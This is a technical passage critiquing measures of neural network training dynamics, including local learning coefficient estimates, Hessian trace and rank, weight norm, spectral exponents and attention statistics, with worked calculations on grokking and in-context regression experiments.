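Hoogland and colleagues attribute the Hessian's poor result to its largest eigenvalues, which dominate the trace and hide finer changes. This is plausible, because each steep direction adds about 1/2 to the estimated LLC, however steep it is. But a few very steep directions don't always hide the other changes, since the trace that Wang and colleagues computed for the language model still showed two of the four transitions.

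The explanation also makes a prediction that one can check. With the sampler settings for this model, a direction with curvature $h$ contributes about

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+1}$$

to the estimated LLC, provided the loss is roughly quadratic near the checkpoint. Reducing $h$ by some amount lowers the estimate by at most half that amount. The estimate falls by 44 between steps 126,000 and 320,000, so some curvatures must shrink by at least 88 in total. If the trace nevertheless rises over this period, other curvatures must grow by more than that. The explanation is right if those are the few largest eigenvalues.

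The model is small enough to check this directly. Its full Hessian has about 2.7 billion entries, or about 11 gigabytes at standard precision. Someone could compute every eigenvalue at a few checkpoints and see which grow and which shrink. The same calculation would also give the Hessian rank at any threshold, which is the measurement that failed for the language model.

Counting the eigenvalues with the formula above would also show whether the LLC's advantage depends on higher-order degeneracy. If the count reproduces the LLC curve, the LLC did better only because the trace was the wrong summary of the Hessian.

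### The learning rate

The learning rate could also have affected the curvature. It was constant for the language model, but here it rose linearly until step 250,000 and then fell. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the displacement grows and training becomes unstable in that direction. Raising the learning rate therefore lowers the maximum curvature at which training is stable.

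The model's optimiser, Adam, rescales the steps, so this exact limit doesn't apply. A rising learning rate may still have helped push the largest eigenvalues down after step 20,000, but the rising rate cannot by itself explain why they rise again from step 120,000, when it was still increasing.

The learning rate schedule is a possible confound for the LLC too. Most of the LLC's fall happens while the learning rate is rising or near its peak, and the noise of large steps tends to drive weights out of steep regions. On the other hand, the LLC has no boundary at step 250,000, where the schedule reverses. If all the runs used the same schedule, the agreement between seeds doesn't show whether the schedule caused the fall, but repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate would.

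### Why the LLC falls after step 40,000

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the LLC falls partly because of layer normalisation, which standardises the activations at each position and multiplies each of them by a learned weight. In the final layer normalisation, a large fraction of these weights go to zero, so the prediction depends on only a handful of the model's 64 dimensions. The change then spreads to earlier layers, particularly the normalisation before the first attention layer. The weights go to zero even without weight decay.

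If the network stops using a dimension, the weights that write to it may no longer matter, which would lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues offer this only as intuition. The argument requires the weights to become exactly zero, and other changes may contribute to the LLC's fall.

The output layer multiplies each normalisation weight $a$ by an output weight $b$, so only the product $ab$ affects the prediction. If both are zero, changing them raises the loss roughly in proportion to $a^2b^2$. This is the cross-shaped loss $x^2y^2$ discussed earlier, whose LLC at the origin is 1/2. A pair of weights in use also contributes 1/2, so shrinking these pairs doesn't by itself lower the exact LLC.

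With the settings for this model, the estimated LLC contribution of such a pair drops from about 0.4 when both weights are 1 to about 0.01 when both are 0. The 64 pairs could therefore account for a fall of about 25, a little under half of the observed 56, without any change in their exact LLC. The Hessian rank also falls, because a pair in use has one curved direction, which it loses at zero. So part of the apparent evidence for higher-order degeneracy may be a change that would also appear in a count of eigenvalues.

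One can see the same change in the weights without evaluating the loss. Hoogland and colleagues plot the fraction of normalisation weights smaller than 0.1, which takes almost no computation. They also plot the singular values of the embedding matrix, where the shrinking direction explains only 2.9% of the variance in the embedded inputs, compared with about 24% for each of the others. The effective rank would show this much less clearly, because it is about 4.7 with these proportions and would be 5 if all five directions were equal.

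Measuring specific weights requires knowing which ones to look at, whereas the LLC covers the whole network. The total weight norm also covers the whole network, and its curve should be easier to interpret here than in grokking because there is no weight decay. Hoogland and colleagues plot the norm for this model but do not compare its turning points with the changes in behaviour.

### No known circuit

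This experiment is a weaker test of circuit detection than the language model experiment, because nobody has reverse engineered the circuit that does the regression. Hoogland and colleagues identified heads that attend to the previous token, to earlier inputs or to earlier outputs, but did not establish how these heads combine to infer the rule. The in-context learning scores show when the model acquires the ability, but two models can have the same score and use different methods.

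The markers could be much stronger. Statisticians know the best possible predictor for this task, ridge regression, which estimates the rule as

$$\hat t=(X^\top X+0.125\,I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs of the earlier examples, $y$ lists their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Comparing the model's predictions with this formula at every checkpoint would show when it begins to behave like the ideal solution, though not how it computes it.

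Simpler models allow a stricter test. *Context Collapse* (2026) studies in-context regression in linear transformers, which have a simplified form of attention. If certain entries of their weight matrices are zero, each layer carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The step moves an implicit estimate of the rule in the direction that reduces the error on the examples, rescaled by a matrix. This result does not carry over to Hoogland and colleagues' model, which has ordinary attention, normalisation and MLPs. But researchers could use a linear transformer's weights to determine when this known algorithm forms, then compare that time with changes in the LLC and the Hessian.

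A control for false alarms would be just as easy to set up. If every training sequence has the same rule, the network can store that rule in its weights instead of inferring it from the examples. Any turn in the LLC or the Hessian that also appears in such a run cannot be specific to in-context learning.

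## Weight norm, spectra and attention statistics during grokking

Unlike the regression task, modular addition has a circuit that researchers have reverse engineered. It is also the task on which the weight norm compares best with the LLC, because the two follow almost the same curve during training.

### The LLC of memorised and rule-based solutions

In 2023, researchers estimated the LLC of small one-layer networks that had learned to add modulo a prime $p$. For primes up to 53, the estimates were close to $8p$, about twice the theoretical value of $4p$ for an idealised network with a single circuit, but they grew in proportion to $p$, as the theory predicts. The largest networks had more than three times as many weights as the smallest, but their estimates were only slightly higher.

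The researchers also trained networks on random operations, which follow no rule, so a network can only memorise the answers. They used 80% of all pairs for training. For $p$ up to 25, the estimated LLC was almost exactly the number of memorised pairs, $0.8p^2$, plus a constant. The fit was worse for larger $p$.

These results suggest that a network's LLC should fall during grokking if the network first memorises the training pairs and later relies on the circuit alone. At $p=23$ the two formulas give about 184 for the circuit and 423 for memorisation, and the gap widens as $p$ grows.

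The estimate also depended little on how many frequencies a network used. At $p=53$, different runs learned between four and seven frequencies, each of which can do the addition separately, and the estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. The researchers argued that a count of Hessian eigenvalues would instead grow with the number of frequencies if the loss required all of them to stay intact, and would be zero if any one of them were enough. This could be an advantage of the LLC over the Hessian rank, but confirming it would require counting the eigenvalues of the same networks. Checking whether the weight norm depends on the number of frequencies would be just as easy.

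### The LLC and the weight norm in the same run

The researchers then estimated the LLC during training. The network is not at a minimum at that stage, so they adjusted the temperature and prevented the sampler from moving along the gradient. The estimate closely followed the test loss, although it used only training data.

A later experiment with a simple grokking model gave the same result. Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect this, since a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples has an expected excess error of about $\lambda/n$. But the experimenters pointed out that this theorem doesn't cover their case, because gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling, more training steps are not more data, and the test loss is not exactly the Bayesian error.

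A reader asked whether the weight norm would predict the test loss as well as the LLC. Another reader repeated the training with slightly different settings, got similar curves in a few runs, and said that training such a small model involves so little information that many measures might capture it. The experimenters then plotted the weight norm, found that its curve was very similar to the LLC's, and concluded that the two measure basically the same thing in this setup.

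They added that this isn't true in general, citing the transformers of Hoogland and colleagues. In the later stages of the regression transformer's training, the weight norm rises while the LLC falls. That model was trained without weight decay, so weight decay may explain why the two measures agree in grokking.

A curve that follows the test loss shows when the clean-up happens, which is the later of the two events in grokking. Testing whether the LLC also changes when the Fourier circuit starts to form requires plotting it next to the restricted and excluded losses of Nanda and colleagues. In their run the weight norm fell steeply only during the clean-up, so an LLC curve with a clear turn at about epoch 1,400 would detect circuit formation better than the weight norm does.

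### Why they might agree

The simplest explanation is that weight decay lowers both the weight norm and the LLC. Once the network fits the training pairs, the training loss is almost zero and weight decay influences the weights more. Memorisation needs weights for individual pairs, while the circuit uses the same few frequencies for every pair and so achieves a low loss with smaller weights. As weight decay removes the memorising weights, the norm falls. The training loss also constrains fewer directions, so the LLC falls.

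In theory, the two quantities are separate. Suppose one starts from a Gaussian prior over the weights, with variance $\sigma^2$, and measures how much probability a region around the solution $w^*$ receives after $n$ examples. If the multiplicity is 1, the negative logarithm of this probability, before normalisation, is approximately

$$nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n+\frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{terms that do not grow with } n.$$

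In the free energy formula, the LLC multiplies $\log n$, while the norm enters through a term that stays constant as $n$ grows. The formula doesn't require a solution with a low LLC to have a small norm, or the reverse. In modular addition the circuit happens to have both a lower LLC and a smaller norm than the memorising solution, so both terms favour it. Because weight decay penalises large weights, the smaller norm may be enough to explain why the network stops memorising, without the lower LLC.

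The estimator could also produce the agreement by itself. Take again the network with two weights and loss $(xy-1)^2$. At every perfect solution the one non-zero curvature is $2(x^2+y^2)=2\|w\|^2$. Inserting this into the formula for the estimate on a quadratic loss gives

$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac12\cdot\frac{2n\beta\|w\|^2}{2n\beta\|w\|^2+\gamma}.$$

So the estimate depends on the weights only through their norm, and it falls when the norm falls, although the LLC is 1/2 at every solution. A real network is more complicated, but weight decay could lower its estimated LLC in the same way without any change in degeneracy. Repeating the estimate with a much smaller pull $\gamma$ tests this. In the example, the smaller pull keeps the estimate close to 1/2 at every norm. If a grokking network's estimated LLC still falls with the smaller pull, the norm's effect on the sampler is not the reason.

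Two other controls during training would separate the norm from the LLC. The first is to rescale all the weights after every step to keep their norm constant. If the network still generalises, the norm can't be used to detect this, so any fall in the LLC provides information that the norm doesn't. The second is to use weight decay that is too weak for grokking. In Verma's transformers for addition modulo 97, almost no run with weight decay below about 0.016 generalised within the training time. A measure that falls as much in these runs as in runs that grok is responding to weight decay rather than to the circuit.

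Comparing runs with different weight decay would not help, because weight decay also affects when grokking happens. When Verma raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the time to generalisation fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. The norm would also shrink sooner with higher weight decay, so the two times would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

### Grokking without weight decay

The most direct way to separate the weight norm from generalisation is to remove weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, did this with a three-layer network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They started from weights eight times the usual size and trained the network on only 1,000 images for 10 million steps.

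In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), training accuracy became near perfect between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and then fell to around 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin describe this fall as a return to chance, although guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

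The weight norm rose throughout the run, so a network can grok while its norm increases, and a detector that relies on a falling norm would miss it. In a control run with weight decay of 0.01, the norm followed its usual pattern, and test accuracy declined only slightly after its peak. In another run, which started from smaller weights, the norm averaged 17.5 before generalisation, 16.8 during it and 27.6 during the collapse. Whether the norm rises or falls therefore depends on how the network is trained.

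Prakash and Martin also tracked three measures that earlier work had proposed as signs of grokking:

- *Activation sparsity* is the share of units whose output is below a threshold. It increased through generalisation and through the collapse, with a slight dip near the best test accuracy. A similar feature appeared in the control run, where no severe collapse followed.
- *Absolute weight entropy* is $-\sum|w|\log|w|$ over all the weights. A sharp decrease was supposed to signal generalisation, but it also decreased sharply during the collapse.
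- *Approximate local circuit complexity* is the change in the network's output probabilities when one sets 10% of the weights to zero. It stayed low during the collapse.

The entropy partly measures the size of the weights. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.23 to the sum, while a weight of −14.78, the most extreme that Prakash and Martin found in the first layer after the collapse, subtracts about 40. A few very large weights can therefore lower the total regardless of the other weights.

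The circuit complexity measure has a misleading name, since it doesn't refer to any known circuit and isn't the LLC. But it is the closest of the three measures to the estimated LLC, because both measure how disturbing the weights affects performance on the training data. It stayed flat during the collapse, which gives some reason to doubt that the LLC would detect a loss of generalisation that leaves the training loss unchanged. This is only a guess, because the two measures disturb the weights in quite different ways.

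Prakash and Martin did not compute the LLC in their 2025 experiments or in the extended version, so their runs show where the norm fails but not whether the LLC succeeds. Computing the LLC on these runs would be a good test. If it falls as test accuracy rises, while the norm is still increasing, the two measure different things even in grokking. Running the same experiment on modular addition would be better, because the circuit there is known, whereas nobody has reverse engineered one in the digit classifier.

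### Heavy-tail exponents

Prakash and Martin's own candidate is the heavy-tail exponent, which one computes from the weights alone. For a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows, one takes the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$, which are the squared singular values divided by $N$. One then fits a power law to the largest of them, so that their density falls off as

$$\rho(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means that more eigenvalues are very large. According to the theory Prakash and Martin use, $\alpha$ is above 5 or 6 in nearly random matrices, close to 2 in well-trained ones and below 2 in overfitted ones.

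In the digit classifier, the average exponent moved through these ranges roughly as the theory predicts. It was also the only one of their measures of the unshuffled network that they found to distinguish all three phases. But the pattern changes from one network to another:

| Network | Before generalisation | Near the best test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no weight decay | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
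| Digits, smaller initial weights | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Modular addition, one layer (Prakash and Martin) | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition, four layers (Verma) | 2.1 at the first checkpoint | 1.4 by epoch 500 | about 1.5 or lower |

In the one-layer transformer, the exponent $\alpha$ rises at the collapse to almost the value it had before generalisation, so it can't be used alone to distinguish these two phases. In Verma's four-layer transformer, $\alpha$ drops below 2 when the network generalises, which would be classed as overfitting under the theory. Because $\alpha$ falls with generalisation in all four networks, its direction of change is more reliable than the threshold of 2. Verma's values come from a single run.

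It is also unclear whether the exponent gives any advance warning of the fall in test accuracy. Prakash and Martin write that the exponent's drop below 2 directly precedes and coincides with the fall, but in the extended version they place the drop just after it.

A second signal comes from randomly shuffling the entries of a weight matrix and comparing its eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes large matrices of independent random numbers. Prakash and Martin call any eigenvalue far above the range of this distribution a correlation trap. In the extended version, they found none in the digit classifier up to the point of best test accuracy, and an average of 7.5 in its first layer after the collapse. In the one-layer transformer for modular addition, the average per layer rose from zero to 4.9. The classifier results do not fully match those in the earlier paper,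 which lists one trap in each of the classifier's first two layers at the best test accuracy.

Shuffling a matrix preserves only the list of its entries, so the number of traps can depend only on that list. In the classifier's first layer, which has 200 rows and 784 columns, the random range of singular values ends at about $\sqrt{200}+\sqrt{784}\approx 42$ times the standard deviation of the weights. A single weight larger in magnitude than this is enough to create a trap. A shift in the average weight of about a tenth of a standard deviation is also enough, because a constant matrix of this shape has a singular value of $\sqrt{200\times784}\approx396$ times its entries. The mean and the largest entry of each matrix might therefore work as well as the trap count, without shuffling or fitting.

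Traps respond to something other than the overall size of the weights. In a follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) changed the overall scale of the weights and still found traps only in the collapse. They also found traps in a GPT-2-style transformer that had learned to combine facts and later lost some of this ability. But they note that some traps are harmless, so finding one doesn't establish that a network is overfitting. Traps matter less than the exponent for detecting circuit formation, because they appear when generalisation is lost, not when the circuit forms.

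### Spectra and the Fourier circuit

The one-layer transformer allows a comparison with the circuit itself. Prakash and Martin used nearly the same design as Nanda and colleagues, with $p=113$, and measured how much of the embedding belongs to each Fourier frequency. Three frequencies dominated in all three phases. Adding up the values that Prakash and Martin report gives their share of the embedding:

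| Phase | Test accuracy | Share of the three frequencies | Exponent of the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalisation | 13% | 28% | 2.8 |
| Best generalisation | 100% | 89% | 1.9 |
| After the collapse | 60% | 12% | 3.6 |

If the embedding were spread evenly over all frequencies, these three frequencies would have a share of about 5%. So the circuit's frequencies were already prominent while the network still failed on most unseen pairs, which fits the early circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues described. The exponent moves in the expected direction each time, but three phases are too few to show whether it changes when the circuit starts to form or only when the memorising weights disappear.

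The power law may also describe this matrix poorly. Prakash and Martin observe that many layers of the generalising network have only one or a few very large eigenvalues instead of a proper tail. An embedding built from three frequencies has about six large eigenvalues, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The standard error of an exponent fitted to $k$ eigenvalues is about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{k}$, which is about 0.4 when $\alpha=2$ and $k=6$.

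The effective rank describes such a matrix more naturally. The Fourier shares set an upper limit on it because their entropy is at least as large as that of the squared singular values. The entropy of the shares is largest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other frequencies. This limits the effective rank, computed from squared singular values, to about 85 before generalisation, 11 at the best test accuracy and 109 after the collapse. These limits allow a large fall followed by a rise but don't prove it. Computing the effective rank from the saved weights would take seconds and show whether this happened.

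### When the effective rank changes

Results on the timing of effective rank appear to conflict. In Truong's networks, the effective rank of the embedding settled long after test accuracy had risen. But Verma reports that Truong Xuan Khanh and colleagues found that normalised spectral entropy crossed a threshold of about 0.61 before generalisation. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank divided by the logarithm of the number of dimensions, so in a 128-dimensional representation the threshold corresponds to an effective rank of $128^{0.61}\approx19$.

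Both findings can be true of the same falling curve, which may cross a threshold early and level off late. The choice between these two points can make the same measure look like an early or a late signal, so a comparison with the LLC would have to use the same criterion for both curves. The two groups also measured different matrices, as the spectral entropy describes the network's internal representations and not its embedding weights.

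Weight decay is a confound here as well. Verma cites a proof by Galanti and colleagues that gradient descent with weight decay tends to lower the rank of a network's weight matrices. If so, the effective rank would fall somewhat in any long run with weight decay. The effective rank therefore needs the same controls that separate the LLC from the norm, such as random labels and weak weight decay.

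Verma measured something similar for the attention heads. He computed the participation ratio, another continuous count of directions, from the eigenvalues $a_i$ of the covariance between the heads' attention patterns:

$$R=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i a_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

With eight heads, $R$ lies between 1 and 8. In the main run, the average over layers fell from 7.0 at epoch 100 to 5.3 at epoch 500 and 2.8 at epoch 20,000. The network generalised early in this period, so most of the fall came afterwards. Four other seeds showed the same general pattern.

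### Attention similarity and entropy spread

Verma's two main statistics are cheap because they need only the attention patterns that the network computes anyway. If a layer has $K$ heads with attention patterns $A_1,\dots,A_K$, the *head similarity* is the average cosine similarity between pairs of patterns,

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(A_i,A_j),$$

averaged over the layers. The *entropy spread* shows how much the heads differ in how widely they distribute their attention. One computes the entropy of each head's pattern, takes the standard deviation across the heads of a layer, and averages over the layers.

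Verma found that, in the median of 50 runs, head similarity rises from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the network generalises. It later falls to about 0.88 as the heads differentiate, while test accuracy stays high. The early rise is reasonably well timed as a sign of generalisation, but Verma did not compare head similarity with the restricted or excluded loss.

Similarity between attention heads is less specific, because it can be high whether or not the network generalises. With a weight decay of 10, all heads end up with identical patterns (a similarity of 1), but the network never generalises. A much larger network, with 85 million weights, ended in the same state at a weight decay of 1. The entropy spread also rises when there is no rule to learn. On random labels, its peak averaged 0.087, the same order of magnitude as for addition in networks with very small heads. Neither statistic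 can be computed for networks without attention, and Verma found that several of these also grok.

He also tried to predict from measurements at epoch 1,000 whether a run would generalise and keep generalising. The best classifier reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was below the 0.85 he had required to call it a predictor. The weight norm, the simpler measure, was more important to the classifier's predictions than either attention statistic, and second only to the weight decay setting.

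### How far the entropy spread agrees with the LLC

Verma estimated the LLC at 11 checkpoints of one run and compared it with the entropy spread. The correlation was 0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.82. He concludes that the two measures complement each other. An interval this wide is compatible with both no relation and a strong one, so the data support only a weaker conclusion.

By the usual formula for confidence intervals, 19 independent checkpoints would be needed for the interval around a correlation of 0.46 to exclude zero, and about 240 to estimate the correlation to within 0.1. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, so even more would be needed here. The checkpoints are also unsuited to studying grokking. Nine of the 11 come from epoch 1,000 or later, long after this network generalised, and the last ones include a late fall in test accuracy to 46%. The correlation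 therefore mostly describes how the measures change after the circuit has formed.

A better comparison would place most checkpoints in the first few hundred epochs and use several seeds. Verma also measured the weight norm and the heavy-tail exponent at the same 11 checkpoints, so both could be correlated with the LLC without new measurements. This would be a first check of whether the LLC and the norm agree in a network with several layers, although the interval would be just as wide.

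### Resetting heads and clipping the norm

Verma also intervened in training rather than only measuring correlations. He compared three versions of each run, using ten seeds at each of two weight decay settings. One version continued normally. In another, he reinitialised two of the eight heads when that seed's entropy spread peaked. In the third, he clipped the weight norm to that seed's median at the same point in training.

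Resetting the heads lowered the peak entropy spread by 0.038 on average. Clipping the norm lowered it by 0.017, a reduction that was not statistically significant. Verma infers that how the heads differentiate depends on their attention patterns and not on the size of the weights. But when he pooled the two weight decay settings, the difference between resetting and clipping was only 0.023, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.044. The difference is clear only at the stronger weight decay of 0.05.

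The outcome measure is also puzzling. If the paired runs were identical until the reset, the reset run had already reached the same peak as the normal run, so its overall peak could not be lower than the normal run's. Either the peak was measured only after the reset, or the runs had diverged before it.

The experiment gives little evidence about the formation of the addition circuit. Verma places head differentiation after generalisation, and every run he included generalised, with no change in final test accuracy. The time of generalisation shifted by an average of 377 iterations. A reset after generalisation can't cause such a shift, so some resets may have come earlier than intended, although the shift was well within the variation between seeds. Testing the norm as a sign of the circuit would require intervening before generalisation, for example by clipping the norm while the excluded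 loss is still rising, and checking whether the circuit forms sooner.

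## The Hessian trace in a grokking quadratic network

Verma compared the LLC with other measures at 11 checkpoints of a single grokking run. Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC and the Hessian trace in 100 runs of a simpler network. They also derived formulas for the network's LLC under certain assumptions. Their runs are the best evidence available on whether the LLC tracks the timing of grokking better than curvature does, but the formulas are harder to reconcile with the measurements.

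### The network and its circuit

The network learns to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 53. Its input is a list of 106 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks $a$ and a 1 that marks $b$. Each of 1,024 hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and each of the 53 outputs is a weighted sum of these squares. With no biases, the network has 162,816 weights. In the standard set-up it trains on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs for 100,000 epochs, with a very weak weight decay of 0.00001.

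Squaring allows the network to multiply. If a neuron gives the weight $\alpha_a$ to the first number and $\beta_b$ to the second, its output is

$$(\alpha_a+\beta_b)^2=\alpha_a^2+2\alpha_a\beta_b+\beta_b^2.$$

The middle term is a product, and addition by rotation needs products of sines and cosines. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that Gromov wrote down explicit weights with which an infinitely wide network of this type performs the Fourier algorithm. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports that he also showed that trained networks reach similar weights when they grok. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since reverse engineered two-layer networks on this task, covering both their training and the final model.

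Circuit formation can be tracked with little computation. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) scores each neuron by how far its weights concentrate on a single frequency, with a score of 1 for a perfectly periodic neuron. In a network learning to add four numbers modulo 11, the average score rose steadily throughout training, although the network showed the usual delay between memorising and generalising. Cullen and colleagues instead date grokking by accuracy on unseen pairs, so their comparison concerns when the network generalises rather than when the circuit starts to form.

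### The LLC and the trace over 100 seeds

The table describes the average curves over the 100 seeds.

| Period | Test accuracy | Estimated LLC | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| After memorisation | low | rises to a peak | rises to a peak |
| Generalisation | rises sharply | falls | falls |
| After generalisation | near its maximum | keeps falling, then levels off | rises |

The Hessian trace and the LLC track each other closely until grokking ends. Both peak before the network generalises and then fall, so the trace worked as well as the LLC for timing this transition, and it is easier to tune.

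The estimated LLC also follows the test loss closely here, so both measures are mainly useful to someone who has no held-out examples.

The large number of seeds makes the shape of the average curves very reliable. Checking how well the two measures agree within a run would require the two peaks and the rise in test accuracy for each seed. Runs on random labels would also be a useful control.

Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other primes, widths, weight decays and learning rates, and the estimated LLC still followed the test loss. They didn't plot the trace in these repeats, so it is known to agree with the LLC for only one set of training settings. They didn't plot the weight norm for any setting. In the earlier experiments on modular addition, the weight norm's curve was very similar to the LLC's, but nobody has checked whether this also holds for the quadratic network.

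Higher learning rates led to less severe grokking and a lower peak in the estimated LLC. Cullen and colleagues measure severity as the average gap between training and test accuracy over all epochs, provided the network eventually generalises. They suggest that large steps keep the network away from regions with a high LLC and so shorten the memorising phase, though they stress that this is an interpretation. Faster training may account for much of the drop in severity. If a higher learning rate takes the network along the same path in half as many epochs, the average gap over a fixed number of epochs also halves. Large steps also tend to keep training out of steep regions, so the peak in the Hessian trace may well fall as the LLC peak does.

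### Why the two measures separate afterwards

After accuracy levels off, the estimated LLC falls while the Hessian trace rises. Cullen and colleagues conclude that continued training, influenced by weight decay, simplifies the network's internal representation and sharpens the directions that still matter. This would leave fewer active directions, each with more curvature. They infer that curvature alone is an incomplete measure of complexity.

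This is possible, but the sampler could produce the same curves even if no direction became inactive. With their settings, a direction contributes substantially to the estimate only if its curvature is at least about 0.5. The table gives the results of the quadratic-loss formula, with this cut-off, for three invented spectra of 100 directions each.

| Spectrum | Hessian trace | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
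|---|---|---|---|
| 100 directions of curvature 1 | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 40 of curvature 5, 60 flat | 200 | 20 | 18 |
| 40 of curvature 5, 60 of curvature 0.1 | 206 | 50 | 23 |

Cullen and colleagues have in mind a change from the first spectrum to the second. A change from the first to the third looks almost the same in both measures, but the exact LLC stays at 50. Longer chains and a weaker pull would distinguish the second spectrum from the third. With a cut-off of 0.01, the estimate would be 20 for the second and 47 for the third.

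Even if their reading is correct, counting the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues would show the same simplification, since the rank falls from 100 to 40 between the first two spectra. The late divergence is therefore better evidence against the trace than against Hessian measures in general.

The rise in the trace has another possible explanation. As with ReLU units, one can rescale a neuron without changing the network's outputs, here by multiplying its incoming weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha^2$. Take one neuron with a single incoming weight $u$ and 53 outgoing weights, and suppose its outputs must form a vector of length 1. At a perfect fit, with the loss equal to half the squared error, the Hessian trace is

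$$53\,u^4+\frac{4}{u^2}.$$

At $u=0.6$ the trace is 18 and the squared weight norm is 8.1. Weight decay would move $u$ towards 1.12, where the squared norm reaches its minimum of 1.9 and the trace is 87. The function and the exact LLC stay the same throughout. If $u$ started above 1.12, weight decay would lower the trace instead, so the example shows only that the trace can rise without a change in what the network has learned.

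The effect of weight decay in these runs depends on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay would shrink the weights by one part in a billion per step, or less than 0.1% over 100,000 epochs of about nine steps each. With Adam, the effect can be much larger if weight decay is added to the gradient, because Adam enlarges small gradients. Training some saved networks further without weight decay would show whether it causes the divergence.

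One could also look for the simplification directly, using the saved weights and no sampler. If the network stops using some directions after it has generalised, then some neurons should shrink to zero or become copies of others, and the effective rank of the hidden layer's outputs should fall.

### How to derive the LLC of this network

The formulas come from counting the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the outputs. Write $w_j$ for the incoming weights of neuron $j$ and $v_{kj}$ for its weight to output $k$. With input $x$, output $k$ is

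$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{kj}(w_j^\top x)^2=x^\top Q_k\,x,\qquad Q_k=\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_{kj}\,w_jw_j^\top.$$

A change in the weights affects the outputs only if it changes at least one of the matrices $Q_k$. For addition modulo $p$, a neuron has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. One direction among these is redundant because of the rescaling by $\alpha$, which leaves $3p-1$. If all $K$ neurons contribute independently and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that changes the matrices, each of these directions adds 1/2 to the LLC:

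$$\lambda_{\text{general}}=\tfrac12K(3p-1).$$

Cullen and colleagues use this as a reference value for the solution that generalises. The value holds if the solution is generic, meaning that no special relations between the neurons make their contributions overlap.

For the memorising solution they follow a theory by Tian, in which the hidden weights hardly move early in training and the output weights do the fitting. With the hidden weights frozen, the outputs depend linearly on the remaining weights and the loss is exactly quadratic. If the hidden layer provides $r$ independent features, each of the $p$ outputs has $r$ directions that matter, and the LLC is $\frac12pr$. For networks with more than $2p-1$ neurons but far fewer than $p^2$, Cullen and colleagues give the range

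$$\tfrac12p(2p-1)\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{memorise}}\;\le\;\tfrac12pK.$$

Each of these values is half the rank of the Hessian, so under the assumptions of the formulas, the LLC adds no information beyond the exact Hessian rank. The quadratic network is therefore well suited to the comparison that failed in the language model. With $p=11$ and 100 neurons, it would have only 3,300 weights, few enough to compute every Hessian eigenvalue at every checkpoint.

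### What linear growth can confirm

In trained networks, the final estimated LLC grew linearly with $p$ at fixed width and linearly with the width at fixed $p$. Cullen and colleagues take this as support for their formula. They also infer that a wide network isn't just a small solution plus redundant neurons, because the LLC of such a network wouldn't depend on its width.

The second inference is reasonable if the estimates track the LLC, but the test of the formula is weak. The number of weights, $3pK$, and the upper limit for memorisation, $\frac12pK$, also grow linearly with both $p$ and $K$. At $p=53$ and $K=1024$, half the number of weights is 81,408 and the formula gives 80,896, a difference of 0.6%. So the straight lines cannot show which solution the network has found, or whether it is more degenerate than a count of weights would suggest.

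The estimator's absolute values aren't reliable enough to settle this. When Cullen and colleagues re-estimated the final LLC of the same trained model with different pulls $\gamma$ and sampler step sizes, the results varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that exact comparisons with the theory are difficult and interpret the estimates only up to an unknown scale.

On a quadratic loss, the estimate can vary this much with $\gamma$ only if most directions lie below the cut-off for part of the range tested. In that part of the range, the estimate is close to a rescaled trace, which may also explain why the two measures agree so closely during grokking. Plotting both against time for several values of $\gamma$ would show whether they separate when the pull is weaker.

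### The formulas predict a rise where the estimate falls

An unknown scale doesn't prevent one from comparing two solutions measured with the same settings. The estimated LLC falls as the network goes from memorising to generalising, so the formula for memorisation should give the larger number. At $p=53$ and $K=1024$ it gives the smaller one:

| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | $\frac12p(2p-1)$ | about 2,783 |
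| Memorising, upper limit | $\frac12pK$ | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic | $\frac12K(3p-1)$ | 80,896 |

The LLC would have to rise at least threefold during grokking. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* describes the singular-learning-theory account of grokking as a ranking of memorising and generalising solutions by their LLC. Among solutions with the same training loss, the theory favours the one with the lower LLC. With these formulas, that would be the memorising solution, so the two are ranked in the wrong order.

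The range for memorisation can be narrowed to its upper limit, 27,136, which is still only a third of the value for generalisation. A neuron that responds to one value of $a$ and one value of $b$ gives a product that is non-zero only for that pair, and sums of squares can isolate this product. The possible features therefore span all 2,809 pairs, and 1,024 random neurons give 1,024 independent features, which puts the value exactly at the limit.

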